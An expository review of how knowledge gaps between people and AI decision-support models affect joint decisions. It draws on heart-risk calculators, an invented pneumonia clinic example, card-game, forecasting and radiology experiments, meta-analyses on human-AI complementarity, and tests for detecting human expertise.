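# Knowledge gaps between people and AI in decision support, and how far user correction closes them

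## When a person and a model know different things

A decision-support system is software that advises on a case while a person makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease, lenders to assess credit, and child-welfare workers to judge calls to a hotline. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) separates the algorithmic decision (the software's score or label) from the final decision (the clinician's diagnosis or treatment). US regulators rely on a similar division. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which medical software falls outside the legal definition of a device. One criterion, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's summary, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the software should let a clinician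 independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician need not rely primarily on it.

That criterion depends on the clinician being able to tell a sound basis from an unsound one, which is harder when the clinician and the software have learned different things. A knowledge gap is a difference between what a person knows about a task and what a model has learned about it, when both aim at the same outcome.

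Suppose a clinician at a walk-in clinic that sees patients of all ages must decide which patients with a cough have pneumonia. Her textbook's rule is to diagnose pneumonia at a temperature of 38 °C or above. That rule is based on young adults, who in this invented example nearly always run a fever with pneumonia. The clinic's software learned from the records of nursing-home residents, many of whom get pneumonia without a fever but breathe fast, so its rule is to diagnose pneumonia at 24 breaths a minute or more. Real rules use more facts than these.

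### How a model learns a rule, and where the rule stops working

A model of this kind starts from past cases with known outcomes. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. Heart-risk calculators are simple enough to show what the numbers are. The Pooled Cohort Equations, which two US cardiology bodies released in 2013, estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, give their form, which comes to this:

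risk = 1 − S₀^exp(L − A)

L is a weighted sum of the patient's risk factors, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. A is the same sum for the average member of the population used to build the equation. S₀ is the share of people with average risk factors who go ten years without a heart attack or stroke. For an average patient, L equals A, the exponent is 1, and the risk is 1 − S₀. The weights, A and S₀ all come from past data on one group of people. The formula still returns a number for a patient from elsewhere, with no sign that anything is wrong.

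Li and colleagues tested the equations on 79,497 adults from the Kailuan community in China. Among men, about 65 events occurred for every 100 that the equations predicted. A newer American calculator, PREVENT, underestimated men's risk by 29.4%. Yet the two were about equally good at ranking men from lower to higher risk. Even China-PAR, a calculator based on Chinese cohort studies of 1998–2001, overestimated risk by 17.7% in men and 48.2% in women.

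Researchers use the term distribution shift when the cases on which people use a model differ statistically from the cases it learned from. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several forms. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the link from inputs to outcome stays the same, as when a model that learned from younger patients is used on older ones. Under concept shift, the link itself changes, for instance because doctors now treat the same condition differently. The two are easy to confuse, as in the walk-in clinic, where the mix of ages has changed but, because neither rule takes age into account, a normal temperature seems to indicate something different than before.

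The right remedy depends on the cause. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that works at one hospital and fails at a second. Investigators see that the patient data differ, so they give more weight to the training cases that resemble the second hospital's patients, but this barely helps. The hospitals turn out to use different monitors, which would give different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

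### Four sources of a knowledge gap

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) attribute differences between human and AI decisions to two asymmetries, in what information each side has and in how well each side processes it. A finer division into four types is more useful for repairing a gap.

The clinician and her software draw on different *past cases*. Grote and Keeling describe a real example. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale developed in the 1960s from a White British population. Researchers later trained a model on X-rays and pain reports from a racially and economically diverse American sample, and its scores accounted for much more of the extra pain that Black patients report than the old scale did. There the model supplied the missing information, unlike the Pooled Cohort Equations in Kailuan, which lacked it.

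A person and a model can also have different evidence about the present case. A child-welfare worker hears the caller on the phone, while the model has years of administrative records. More training on the same records would not let the model hear the call. According to *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), field research indicates that people often do not know which information only they have, which makes that information harder to use.

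Differences in *concepts* are harder to spot. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, for ideas that do not appear in human games. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on one side of the board, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other. Four top grandmasters studied examples of these ideas and got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. The study scored them on whether they matched AlphaZero's choice, which is a fair stand-in for a good move only because AlphaZero is so strong. People and machines can also use the same word for different concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that even concepts they seem to share, such as sentiment, would differ on close inspection. In the clinic, a clinician might use "breathless"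 when a patient cannot finish a sentence, while the software might use it for a breath count above 24.

Finally, a person and a model can differ in *skill*. Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, use "knowledge imbalance" for tasks on which the AI alone is substantially more accurate than the user alone. They asked laypeople to name uncommon birds from photographs. The laypeople had the same photographs as the model but mostly could not name the birds. Such an imbalance is an average over many cases, so it is a reason to lean towards the model but does not show whether the person or the model is right about a particular bird.

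*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) lists different objectives, along with different information and different models of the world, as things that can make a human and an algorithm useful to each other. For user correction, differences in objectives need separate treatment. Suppose the clinic's owners had tuned the software to keep antibiotic use down, while the clinician wants to miss no pneumonia. The software and the clinician could share every fact and probability and still disagree. Real systems can have this problem because of the quantity they predict. Grote and Keeling cite research which found that using health costs to allocate care may put Black patients at a disadvantage. A model can predict costs accurately without identifying who is ill, and more medical knowledge from the user will not fix that.

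### Four patients

In the earlier clinic example, everyone wants the right diagnosis. Four patients come in with a cough, and a later scan establishes what each of them had.

| Patient | Temperature | Breaths per minute | Clinician's rule | Model's rule | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-year-old | 39.1 °C | 18 | pneumonia | no pneumonia | pneumonia |
| 81-year-old | 37.2 °C | 28 | no pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia |
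| 35-year-old | 36.9 °C | 16 | no pneumonia | no pneumonia | no pneumonia |
| 58-year-old | 38.4 °C | 30 | pneumonia | pneumonia | no pneumonia (a blood clot in the lung) |

*Agreement* is how often the model's answers match the user's answers or rules, whether or not either is right. *Accuracy* is how often an answer matches the true outcome. In this example, agreement is two out of four, and the clinician and the model each have an accuracy of two out of four. If the clinic replaces the model's rule with the clinician's, agreement rises to four out of four, but the model's accuracy stays at two out of four. The model now misses the 81-year-old's pneumonia, which it caught under the old rule, and the patient goes home without treatment.

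The *joint decision* is what the clinician decides after she has seen the model's answer. *Over-reliance* means following the model when it is wrong, as when its answer leads her not to treat the 24-year-old. *Under-reliance* means rejecting the model's answer when it is right, as when she sends the 81-year-old home despite it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, defines them in nearly the same way, as accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice.

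In the case of the 58-year-old, the clinician follows wrong advice, but she would have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's first answer matches the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally defines the level of reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human one. In the clinic, only the cases of the 24-year-old and the 81-year-old count towards it.

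A reliance level is easy to misread because the same level can produce different accuracy. If the clinician follows the model on the 81-year-old and keeps her own answer on the 24-year-old, her reliance is 50% and she gets three patients out of four right. If she does the reverse, her reliance is still 50%, but she gets only one right. She would get two right by either always or never following the model.

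Three out of four is an example of *complementarity*, a joint decision that is more accurate than either the person or the model alone. It depends on the two making different mistakes and on the clinician choosing the correct answer when they disagree. Choosing between the two answers can't help the 58-year-old, because both are wrong. If the clinic had copied the clinician's rule into the software, three out of four would have been impossible, because neither the clinician nor the model could then have caught the other's errors.

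In an experiment on house prices, Hemmer and colleagues produced complementarity, where people and a model together do better than either alone. Participants made an estimate, saw a model's estimate and then gave a final one. When they also had a photograph of the house, which the model lacked, their final estimates were off by $148,009 on average, compared with $163,080 for the model alone and $200,510 for the people alone. Without the photograph, their final estimates were off by $160,095, too close to the model's error to count as an improvement.

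In clinical work the result is less dependable. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases into eight combinations, according to whether the clinician's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were right. Final decisions were more accurate than both the unaided clinicians and the AI alone in three of the seven studies they analysed. In one of the other four, which used knee MRI scans and a simulated AI, radiologists relied on the advice far too little. They kept their answer in 238 of the 284 cases where they started out wrong and the advice was correct, and switched in only 21 of the 223 where they started out right and the advice was wrong. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 76% unaided and 80% for the AI.

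### Overrides and corrections

The clinician *overrides* the software when she rejects its answer for the 24-year-old and prescribes antibiotics. The patient gets the right treatment, but the software doesn't change and will miss the next feverish student too. Gomez and colleagues describe this one-way arrangement as the most common form of AI advice. The system recommends, and the user accepts or declines but can't give the model any input.

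A *correction* is user input that is meant to change what the model outputs. It can apply to a single case or to a rule. The clinician might correct only the 24-year-old's record, so that it reads "pneumonia". Or she might add a line to the rule that applies to every patient from then on: diagnose pneumonia at 38 °C or above, whatever the breathing rate. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) likewise contrasts local corrections of single instances with edits to the rules that govern the whole model. Its study deliberately created a knowledge gap and let participants edit a model's rules.

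The wider correction can fix more errors but also introduce more. With the new fever line, the software gets three of the four patients right instead of two. But if an 80-year-old arrives with a cold, normal breathing and a fever of 38.5 °C from a urinary infection, the new rule diagnoses pneumonia, whereas the old rule would have given the right answer. A more careful edit would apply the fever line only to patients under 65. That edit also gets three of the original four patients right, so those cases aren't enough to tell which edit is better.

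Telling the edits apart requires testing them on cases that played no part in suggesting them. Li and colleagues did this when they corrected the heart-risk equations. For one version, they used 60% of their participants to replace S₀ and the averages with local values, keeping the original weights. They then checked the result on the other 40%, where predicted risks matched observed risks better than before. The check must also use the kind of patient the system will be used for. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) trains a model on one hospital's patients and evaluates it at three others whose patients differ in age and ethnicity, with some outcomes unobserved. The walk-in clinic would also have unobserved outcomes. If the clinician orders scans only when she suspects pneumonia or the software flags it, the cases both miss may never enter the records.

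Even complete records can leave room for dispute. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) compared the two American heart-risk calculators on 193,885 patients in California. PREVENT's predictions were closer to actual outcomes overall, but those of the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) were closer among patients who took no statins during the following years. Part of that reversal may be an artefact, because patients who have a heart attack in the first year have had little time to fill a prescription and so tend to be counted as untreated. Still, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs a forecast of what would happen without treatment, which is different from a forecast of what will happen.

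All of this evidence arrives after the decision. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that people can establish complementarity only after the fact and cannot measure it directly while they are deciding. The clinician has to act before the scan comes back. When she and the software disagree, it is unclear whether her decision about this patient, the software's rule, her own rule, or nothing should change, and how anyone would know that the change had helped.

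## What a knowledge gap does to joint decisions

Nobody at the walk-in clinic could list everything the clinician knows and the software doesn't, so when a joint decision there goes wrong, it is hard to say how much the knowledge gap contributed. Experimenters get around this by creating a knowledge gap on purpose, called a *controlled mismatch*, so that they know its source and size. The easiest to follow is a card game.

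### A card game with an adjustable gap

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, recruited 703 people online. About 400 of them played a card game in four groups, and the rest supplied data for adjusting the AI. Each round used a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 of them, and the game picked one card at random from the whole pile. The player guessed its colour and rated, from 0 to 100, their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both their guess and their rating. A correct final guess won a point and a wrong one lost a point.

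The AI is *calibrated*, meaning that across all rounds where its confidence is 54%, the card is red 54% of the time. The designers ensured this by pairing the piles at each confidence level, so that one has more red than the AI's figure and the other has less by the same amount. The AI is therefore right on average but somewhat off about every pile. The player's 21 cards are evidence about which of the two piles is on the table.

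The experimenters then biased which cards the player saw. In one group, they pulled the displayed share of red towards the AI's confidence. If the pile had a higher share of red than the AI's confidence, each black card was four times as likely to be shown as each red card. If the pile had a lower share, the odds were reversed. In another group, they used the same odds to push the displayed share away from the AI's confidence. A third group saw an unbiased sample.

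Suppose the AI's confidence is 54% and the two piles have 45 and 25 red cards. These piles are invented, but with the game's odds the 21 displayed cards would typically look like this:

| Pile | Chance of red | AI's confidence | Red cards shown, no bias | Red cards shown, biased away from AI | Red cards shown, biased towards AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 red, 20 black | 69% | 54% | 14 or 15 | 18 or 19 | 9 |
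| 25 red, 40 black | 38% | 54% | 8 | 3 | 14 |

The bias towards the AI is strong enough to reverse which pile looks redder. The player sees 9 red cards out of 21 when the pile is mostly red and 14 when it is mostly black, and so leans towards the wrong colour each time. The AI's figure is the same in both cases, so it doesn't help the player tell the piles apart. To guess well, the player would have to bet red after seeing 9 red cards and black after seeing 14, which nobody would do without knowing about the bias. Biasing the display away from the AI exaggerates the difference between the piles but keeps them in the right order.

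The study's measure of this problem is the *maximum alignment error*. Let Y = 1 mean that the card is red, H the player's confidence in red, and A the AI's:

maximum alignment error = max over h ≤ h′, a ≤ a′ of [ P(Y = 1 | A = a, H = h) − P(Y = 1 | A = a′, H = h′) ]

If the player and the AI are both at least as confident of red in one kind of round as in another, red should be at least as common in that kind. The error is the largest amount by which red is less common there instead, across all such pairs. In the table's last column, the player is less confident of red in the 45-red pile and the AI is equally confident about both piles, yet red is more common in the 45-red pile by 31 percentage points. That pair alone gives an error of 0.31. The other two columns give no error.

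With players' confidence grouped into four levels, the error across all the real piles was 0.2 in the group whose cards were biased towards the AI, 0.1 in the group whose cards were biased away from it, and 0.06 in the unbiased group. The same two researchers had shown in earlier theoretical work that misalignment limits how well players can do if they become more willing to bet red whenever their own confidence or the AI's goes up, as sensible players would.

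The groups differed in how many rounds had misleading cards, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared players according to whether their first guess was the pile's more common colour. When it was not, players in each of the two better-aligned groups corrected their guess more often than players in the group with cards biased towards the AI, by at least 15 percentage points.

The design accounts for part of that difference. For example, a pile might have 36 red cards out of 65 (55%) while the display shows only 6 red out of 21, so the player wrongly guesses black. When the bias is away from the AI, the AI's confidence for a display like this is typically above the pile's true share, say 69%, which pushes the player back towards red. When the bias is towards the AI, its confidence is typically below the true share, say 38%, which seems to confirm the mistake.

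Testing the AI alone would not have revealed this problem. The AI was equally accurate in all three groups by design, and its measured calibration was slightly better in the worst-aligned group than in the others. The theory explains only part of the loss. The researchers calculated the best accuracy a sensible player could have reached in each group, and it hardly differed between groups. Players' actual accuracy differed more, so most of the difference between groups came from players falling short of the best accuracy they could have reached.

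A fourth group saw cards biased towards the AI, but with the AI's confidence figures adjusted. Using the rounds of the 302 additional players, the researchers sorted cases by the player's confidence and then by the AI's, and replaced the AI's figure in each bin with the actual share of red. The maximum error fell from 0.2 to 0.12, but the share of good final guesses rose by only 0.02, and the evidence for even that gain was weak for players whose first guess was wrong. The researchers suggest that finer bins or more data would improve the results.

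### Cases unlike those the model learned from

In the card game, the player's extra evidence was sometimes misleading. People may have more to contribute when the model faces cases unlike those it was trained on. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) studied this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, using two sets of criminal-justice records and one set of online biographies. The models predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and which of five professions a biography described. To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers left the youngest defendants (those under 25 or 26) and the shortest biographies out of the training data. For each task, 1,296 crowdworkers judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, with different kinds of help. The table gives the percentage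 correct for unaided people and for the model alone.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On familiar cases, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. Liu and colleagues expected people with help to do better than the model on unfamiliar cases, but assisted people did not significantly beat it in any task. The shortfall was smaller than on familiar cases, though assisted people were still clearly behind the model on professions.

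The table suggests why. The model lost between 7 and 14 percentage points on unfamiliar cases, but unaided people also lost about 5 points on the two criminal-justice tasks. The crowdworkers had no special knowledge of young defendants, and people can make up for a gap in a model's knowledge only if they know something about the cases it missed. On those two tasks, people followed wrong predictions less often when the defendants were unfamiliar, which was enough for them to do about as well as the weakened model.

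Some participants also got an interactive explanation, with sliders that let them change a defendant's age or number of past arrests and see how the prediction changed. On the criminal-justice tasks, people with this tool were more likely to call the assistance useful, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis found that they were more likely to fixate on features such as age and race, and that they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. The interviews suggest a possible reason. The model had learned that defendants charged with violent offences were *less* likely to break the terms of release, and one participant thought it should be the other way round. The researchers suggest that people facing serious consequences may behave more carefully. The explanation showed the pattern but gave no reason for it, and participants found the reason hard to work out.

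These were linear models from 2021, trained on a handful of facts or on word counts, and their scores are weak evidence of how current AI would perform. The more lasting lesson is that testing only on familiar cases, as most evaluations did then, shows the model at its best and leaves people the least to add.

### Answers that users cannot check

Sometimes the person is the one who lacks a fact. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about which non-Swedish actress starred in a film. The system answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows a paragraph about the film. The answer is wrong because Vikander is Swedish, but the paragraph doesn't mention that.

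The researchers used responses from 95 people, who each judged ten answers from a small language model of a type that dates from 2018. Seven of the answers were right and three were wrong. Some people saw only the paragraph that contained the answer, while others also saw a background paragraph with the missing fact. The model may not have needed that fact, since the researchers chose questions that it answered the same way with or without the background. It could have learned the fact in training or used a shortcut that happened to work, and users had no way to tell which.

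People accepted 61% of the wrong answers without the background and 47% with it, and they accepted right answers about as often either way. The background therefore reduced over-reliance, but people still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers when the evidence against those answers was on the screen. Highlighting the relevant sentences made no difference.

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which was not statistically significant. Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would have scored 70%. Accepting the system's answers was therefore not a bad policy, and the more serious problem was people's confidence. One participant noticed that an article covered only one of the two games in the question, but still chose "certain" because the AI seemed to be right most of the time. The background made people more confident in their correct judgments, but apparently also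 in their mistaken ones, for which average confidence rose from 3.55 to 3.89 on a five-point scale. This is awkward for a system that accepts corrections, because users who are confidently wrong are probably more likely to submit them.

### What makes people override

Accuracy scores don't show how a person decides to override a model. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or what profession a biography described. Participants first answered alone, then saw the same cases again with a model's prediction and an explanation.

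Participants overrode the model for three reasons. Some had a strong view of the outcome before they looked at the explanation. One, for example, believed that truckers who haul private goods earn a lot, and ignored the model's prediction for a truck driver. Others thought part of the explanation was wrong, such as too much weight on age. And some noticed a sign that the model was unreliable on that kind of case. An override made for any of these reasons can still be wrong.

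People made more accurate decisions with example-based explanations than with feature-based ones. A feature-based explanation showed how much each fact or word had contributed to the model's prediction. An example-based explanation showed the two most similar past cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The model got 62.5% of the cases in the study right, and people alone got about 60%. With feature-based explanations, people scored 60.6% on incomes and 64.4% on professions. With examples, they scored 71.1% and 71.2%, better than the model or people alone.

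The difference came from the cases where the model was wrong. In those cases, participants whose first answer had been right ended up with the right answer 13 of 31 times with feature-based explanations and 24 of 38 times with examples. If the model had been wrong on both of the similar cases shown as examples, participants took this as a warning and went back to their own view. Participants who knew little about an occupation tended to look for a flaw in the feature-based explanation, find none and defer to the model.

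Examples helped even when the person and the model were both wrong at first, as the clinician and her software were about the 58-year-old. Participants reached the right answer in 10 of 40 such cases with examples and in 3 of 47 with feature-based explanations. Examples can help here because they show the true outcomes of past cases, which is evidence that neither the person's first answer nor the model's prediction had provided.

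With only 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, the study supports only tentative conclusions. The researchers also deliberately included extra cases that the model got wrong. The models scored 75% and 81% on ordinary test cases, which would have been much harder to beat. A 2026 meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that explanations add little on average to what people gain from AI advice alone, and that studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. It found no significant effect of explanation type. The benefit of examples may therefore depend on details such as showing the true answers, which "example-based" explanations don't always do.

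### Private information and the habit of splitting the difference

The house-price experiment of Hemmer and colleagues showed that people can improve on a model when they have a photograph that it lacks. However, they may not get the full benefit of the extra information. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied people who forecast demand for 20 products. These people saw an algorithm's forecast and sometimes had information that the algorithm lacked.

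They suspected that people would take a weighted average of the two forecasts and use the same weight every time:

final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas, but the manager knows that a school is about to buy 40 more, so she expects 140. The algorithm also forecasts 100 raincoats. The manager has no special information about raincoats and guesses 120. If she averages the two forecasts each time, she predicts 120 umbrellas and 110 raincoats, when she should have predicted 140 and 100. No constant weight gives both answers, because the weight on her own forecast should be 1 for umbrellas and 0 for raincoats. With any weight in between, she follows the algorithm too closely when she knows something it doesn't and not closely enough when she has nothing to add.

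The experiment confirmed the habit, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they discouraged people from averaging and encouraged them to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, and error fell by 34%.

The improvement seems to come from changing the question that people answer. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* makes the same point with mathematical models. It proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for what they know and the algorithm doesn't use. The manager would answer "plus 40" for umbrellas and "nothing" for raincoats, so the stray guess of 120 raincoats would not enter the calculation. The paper proves that, because people's judgments contain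 random error, this question leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a forecast.

All of this assumes that people can tell which of their knowledge the AI lacks. The forecasters could tell better once they knew the algorithm's inputs. It is much harder for a doctor who has looked at the same image as the AI.

### Radiologists, and counting the same evidence twice

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues on radiologists who used AI predictions. The paper compares the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence using the standard method, Bayes' rule. It finds that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the overlap between what they had seen and what the AI's prediction reflected.

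When a person and an AI rely on the same evidence, the person may count it twice. Suppose the odds of a disease are 1 to 8 before a radiologist looks at a scan, and a certain shadow multiplies those odds by four. If she sees the shadow, she should move to odds of 4 to 8, a probability of 33%. If the AI then flags the scan based on the same shadow, she has learned nothing new. But if she treats the flag as separate evidence, she multiplies by four again and gets 16 to 8, or 67%, and may order treatment as a result. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* and include it in a general model of when AI assistance improves human decisions and when it makes them worse.

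Agarwal's team concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a similar result from a later experiment on fact-checking. People reacted too little to confident AI predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they distrusted the AI. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain cases along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

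Dividing the cases has its own problems. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, gave 198 people 80 wildlife photographs in which a model was unsure whether an animal was present. They chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. With no message about the model, people were right 58.4% of the time. When told only that the model had deferred to a human, they were right 61.9% of the time, perhaps because they looked harder. Showing them the model's guess made them less accurate.

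The model's guess did harm because people and the model tended to get the same pictures wrong. When the model was right, most people would have been right anyway, so its guess could add only about 5 points. When it was wrong, people were close to chance and easy to sway, and seeing the guess without being told of the deferral lowered their accuracy by nearly 9 points. Much as in the card game with cards biased towards the AI, the advice is least useful when its errors coincide with the person's.

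The two studies disagree about whether to show an uncertain prediction. One likely reason is that the wildlife model was no better than chance on the selected images, whereas uncertain predictions are often still somewhat informative. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their result would apply to other data or other kinds of user. Where the law or professional duty requires a person to make every decision, people cannot leave the high-confidence cases to the AI.

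### Where the average stands

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second figure was −0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which are most of decision support. Neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

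The team's later work still finds a loss, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor that updates itself as new studies appear, puts the gain over people alone at 0.53, based on 1,955 results. Compared with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, the figure is −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). That interval overlaps with the 2024 one, so it isn't good evidence that the loss has grown, but the loss hasn't shrunk. The second comparison uses only 171 results because it requires studies that also measured the AI alone. Most studies that report a benefit from AI assistance can't show whether the AI would have done better by itself.

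The results vary widely around these averages. For knowledge gaps, the most informative split in the 2024 analysis is whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same 73% accuracy on different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI.

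If people blended the two answers in fixed proportions, they would do worse than the better side in both tasks. To get the bird result, they must have picked the right moments to listen to the AI. The meta-analysts guess that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That would explain both results, but their data can't confirm it.

People working with a stronger AI can sometimes do better than the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o, a chatbot model released in 2024, got 71% of problems right alone, which was better than the average person, and people working with it did better still. They could question the model and check its reasoning, rather than only accept or reject a single prediction. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes the poor average result to too little attention to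 human learning. That is plausible for experiments lasting a few minutes, and the card-game researchers also suspected that their players would have improved with more rounds.

### When people can use what they know

These experiments suggest that a larger knowledge gap between a person and a model can improve their joint decisions, depending on whether the person can tell, in the case at hand, that they have information the model lacks.

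When people could not tell where the gap lay, joint decisions were less accurate than the model's alone. The people judging hotel reviews and familiar defendants knew less than the model but still overruled it, often in the wrong places. In the question-answering study, a missing fact instead led people to accept an error they could not see. The card players whose samples were biased towards the AI are the hardest case, because their evidence was real and would have helped them if they had known how the game selected it. They took it at face value and made the same mistakes as the AI.

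The forecasters and the radiologists, by contrast, had useful knowledge, but achieved only part of the gain it made possible. The forecasters gave their own view the same weight whether or not it contained anything new. The radiologists trusted their own reading too much, and also treated information that repeated it as an independent second opinion. A general instruction to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not have fixed either problem, because it would only have shifted the weight in every case.

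The people who did gain had specific information to use. The house-price participants knew they were looking at a photograph, and people in the think-aloud study could see that the model had failed on two similar cases. The simplest such aid in any of these experiments, telling forecasters which facts the algorithm used, cut their error by a quarter without any change to the algorithm.

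## Finding out who holds the missing knowledge

A disagreement between the clinician at the walk-in clinic and her software doesn't show that she has knowledge the model lacks. Before she corrects the software, the clinic needs to decide whether the model, the clinician or neither should change.

Comparing the accuracy of a person and a model and correcting whichever does worse can fail, and *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows why. Suppose an outcome depends on two facts. A model has only one of them but uses it precisely. An expert has both but treats each as simply high or low, and makes some random errors. The model can be much more accurate than the expert, even though the expert knows something that no model restricted to the one fact could learn.

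### Swapping judgements between matching cases

Alur and colleagues detect such knowledge by comparing cases that have the same model inputs. The clinic's software uses only breathing rate, so it can't distinguish between two patients with the same breathing rate. If the clinician suspects pneumonia in one and not the other, she must be using something else. Swapping her two judgements should usually add errors if that something is useful, but wouldn't make her less accurate on average if it is worthless.

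Suppose the clinic finds 100 such pairs, and a scan has established what every patient had.

| Clinician's judgements | Outcomes | Pairs | Effect of swapping her judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both patients | Any | 60 | None |
| Different | Same for both patients | 28 | None |
| Different | Different, and she was right about both | 10 | Two more errors per pair |
| Different | Different, and she was wrong about both | 2 | Two fewer errors per pair |

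Only the last 12 pairs are informative. If her judgements reflected only breathing rate, she would have a 50% chance of getting each of those pairs right, and would get ten or more right only about 2% of the time. She probably does know something the software doesn't use. The clinic would have learned very little if she had got seven right, because she would get seven or more right by luck 39% of the time.

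The researchers applied this test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit to hospital, a decision that a standard risk score, calculated from nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, can also guide. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but would have missed 27% of those who needed admission. Lowering the cut-off to admit anyone with a score above 1 would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, almost as many as the doctors did, with fewer needless admissions.

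On these figures, the score was arguably better than the doctors' judgment, and a hospital might well use it instead. But the doctors were using something the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two.

### Groups of cases that no model can separate

Exact matches are rare when the input is an image. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that a whole class of models can't tell apart. A group S qualifies if, for every model f in the class,

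|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In some groups of cases, no model in a given class makes predictions whose covariance with the outcome exceeds a small tolerance, α. If a person's judgements do follow the outcome in such a group, a simple formula that uses those judgements will predict it better than every model in the class. Leaving aside a small allowance for α, the formula reduces the average squared error by at least four times the square of the covariance between judgement and outcome.

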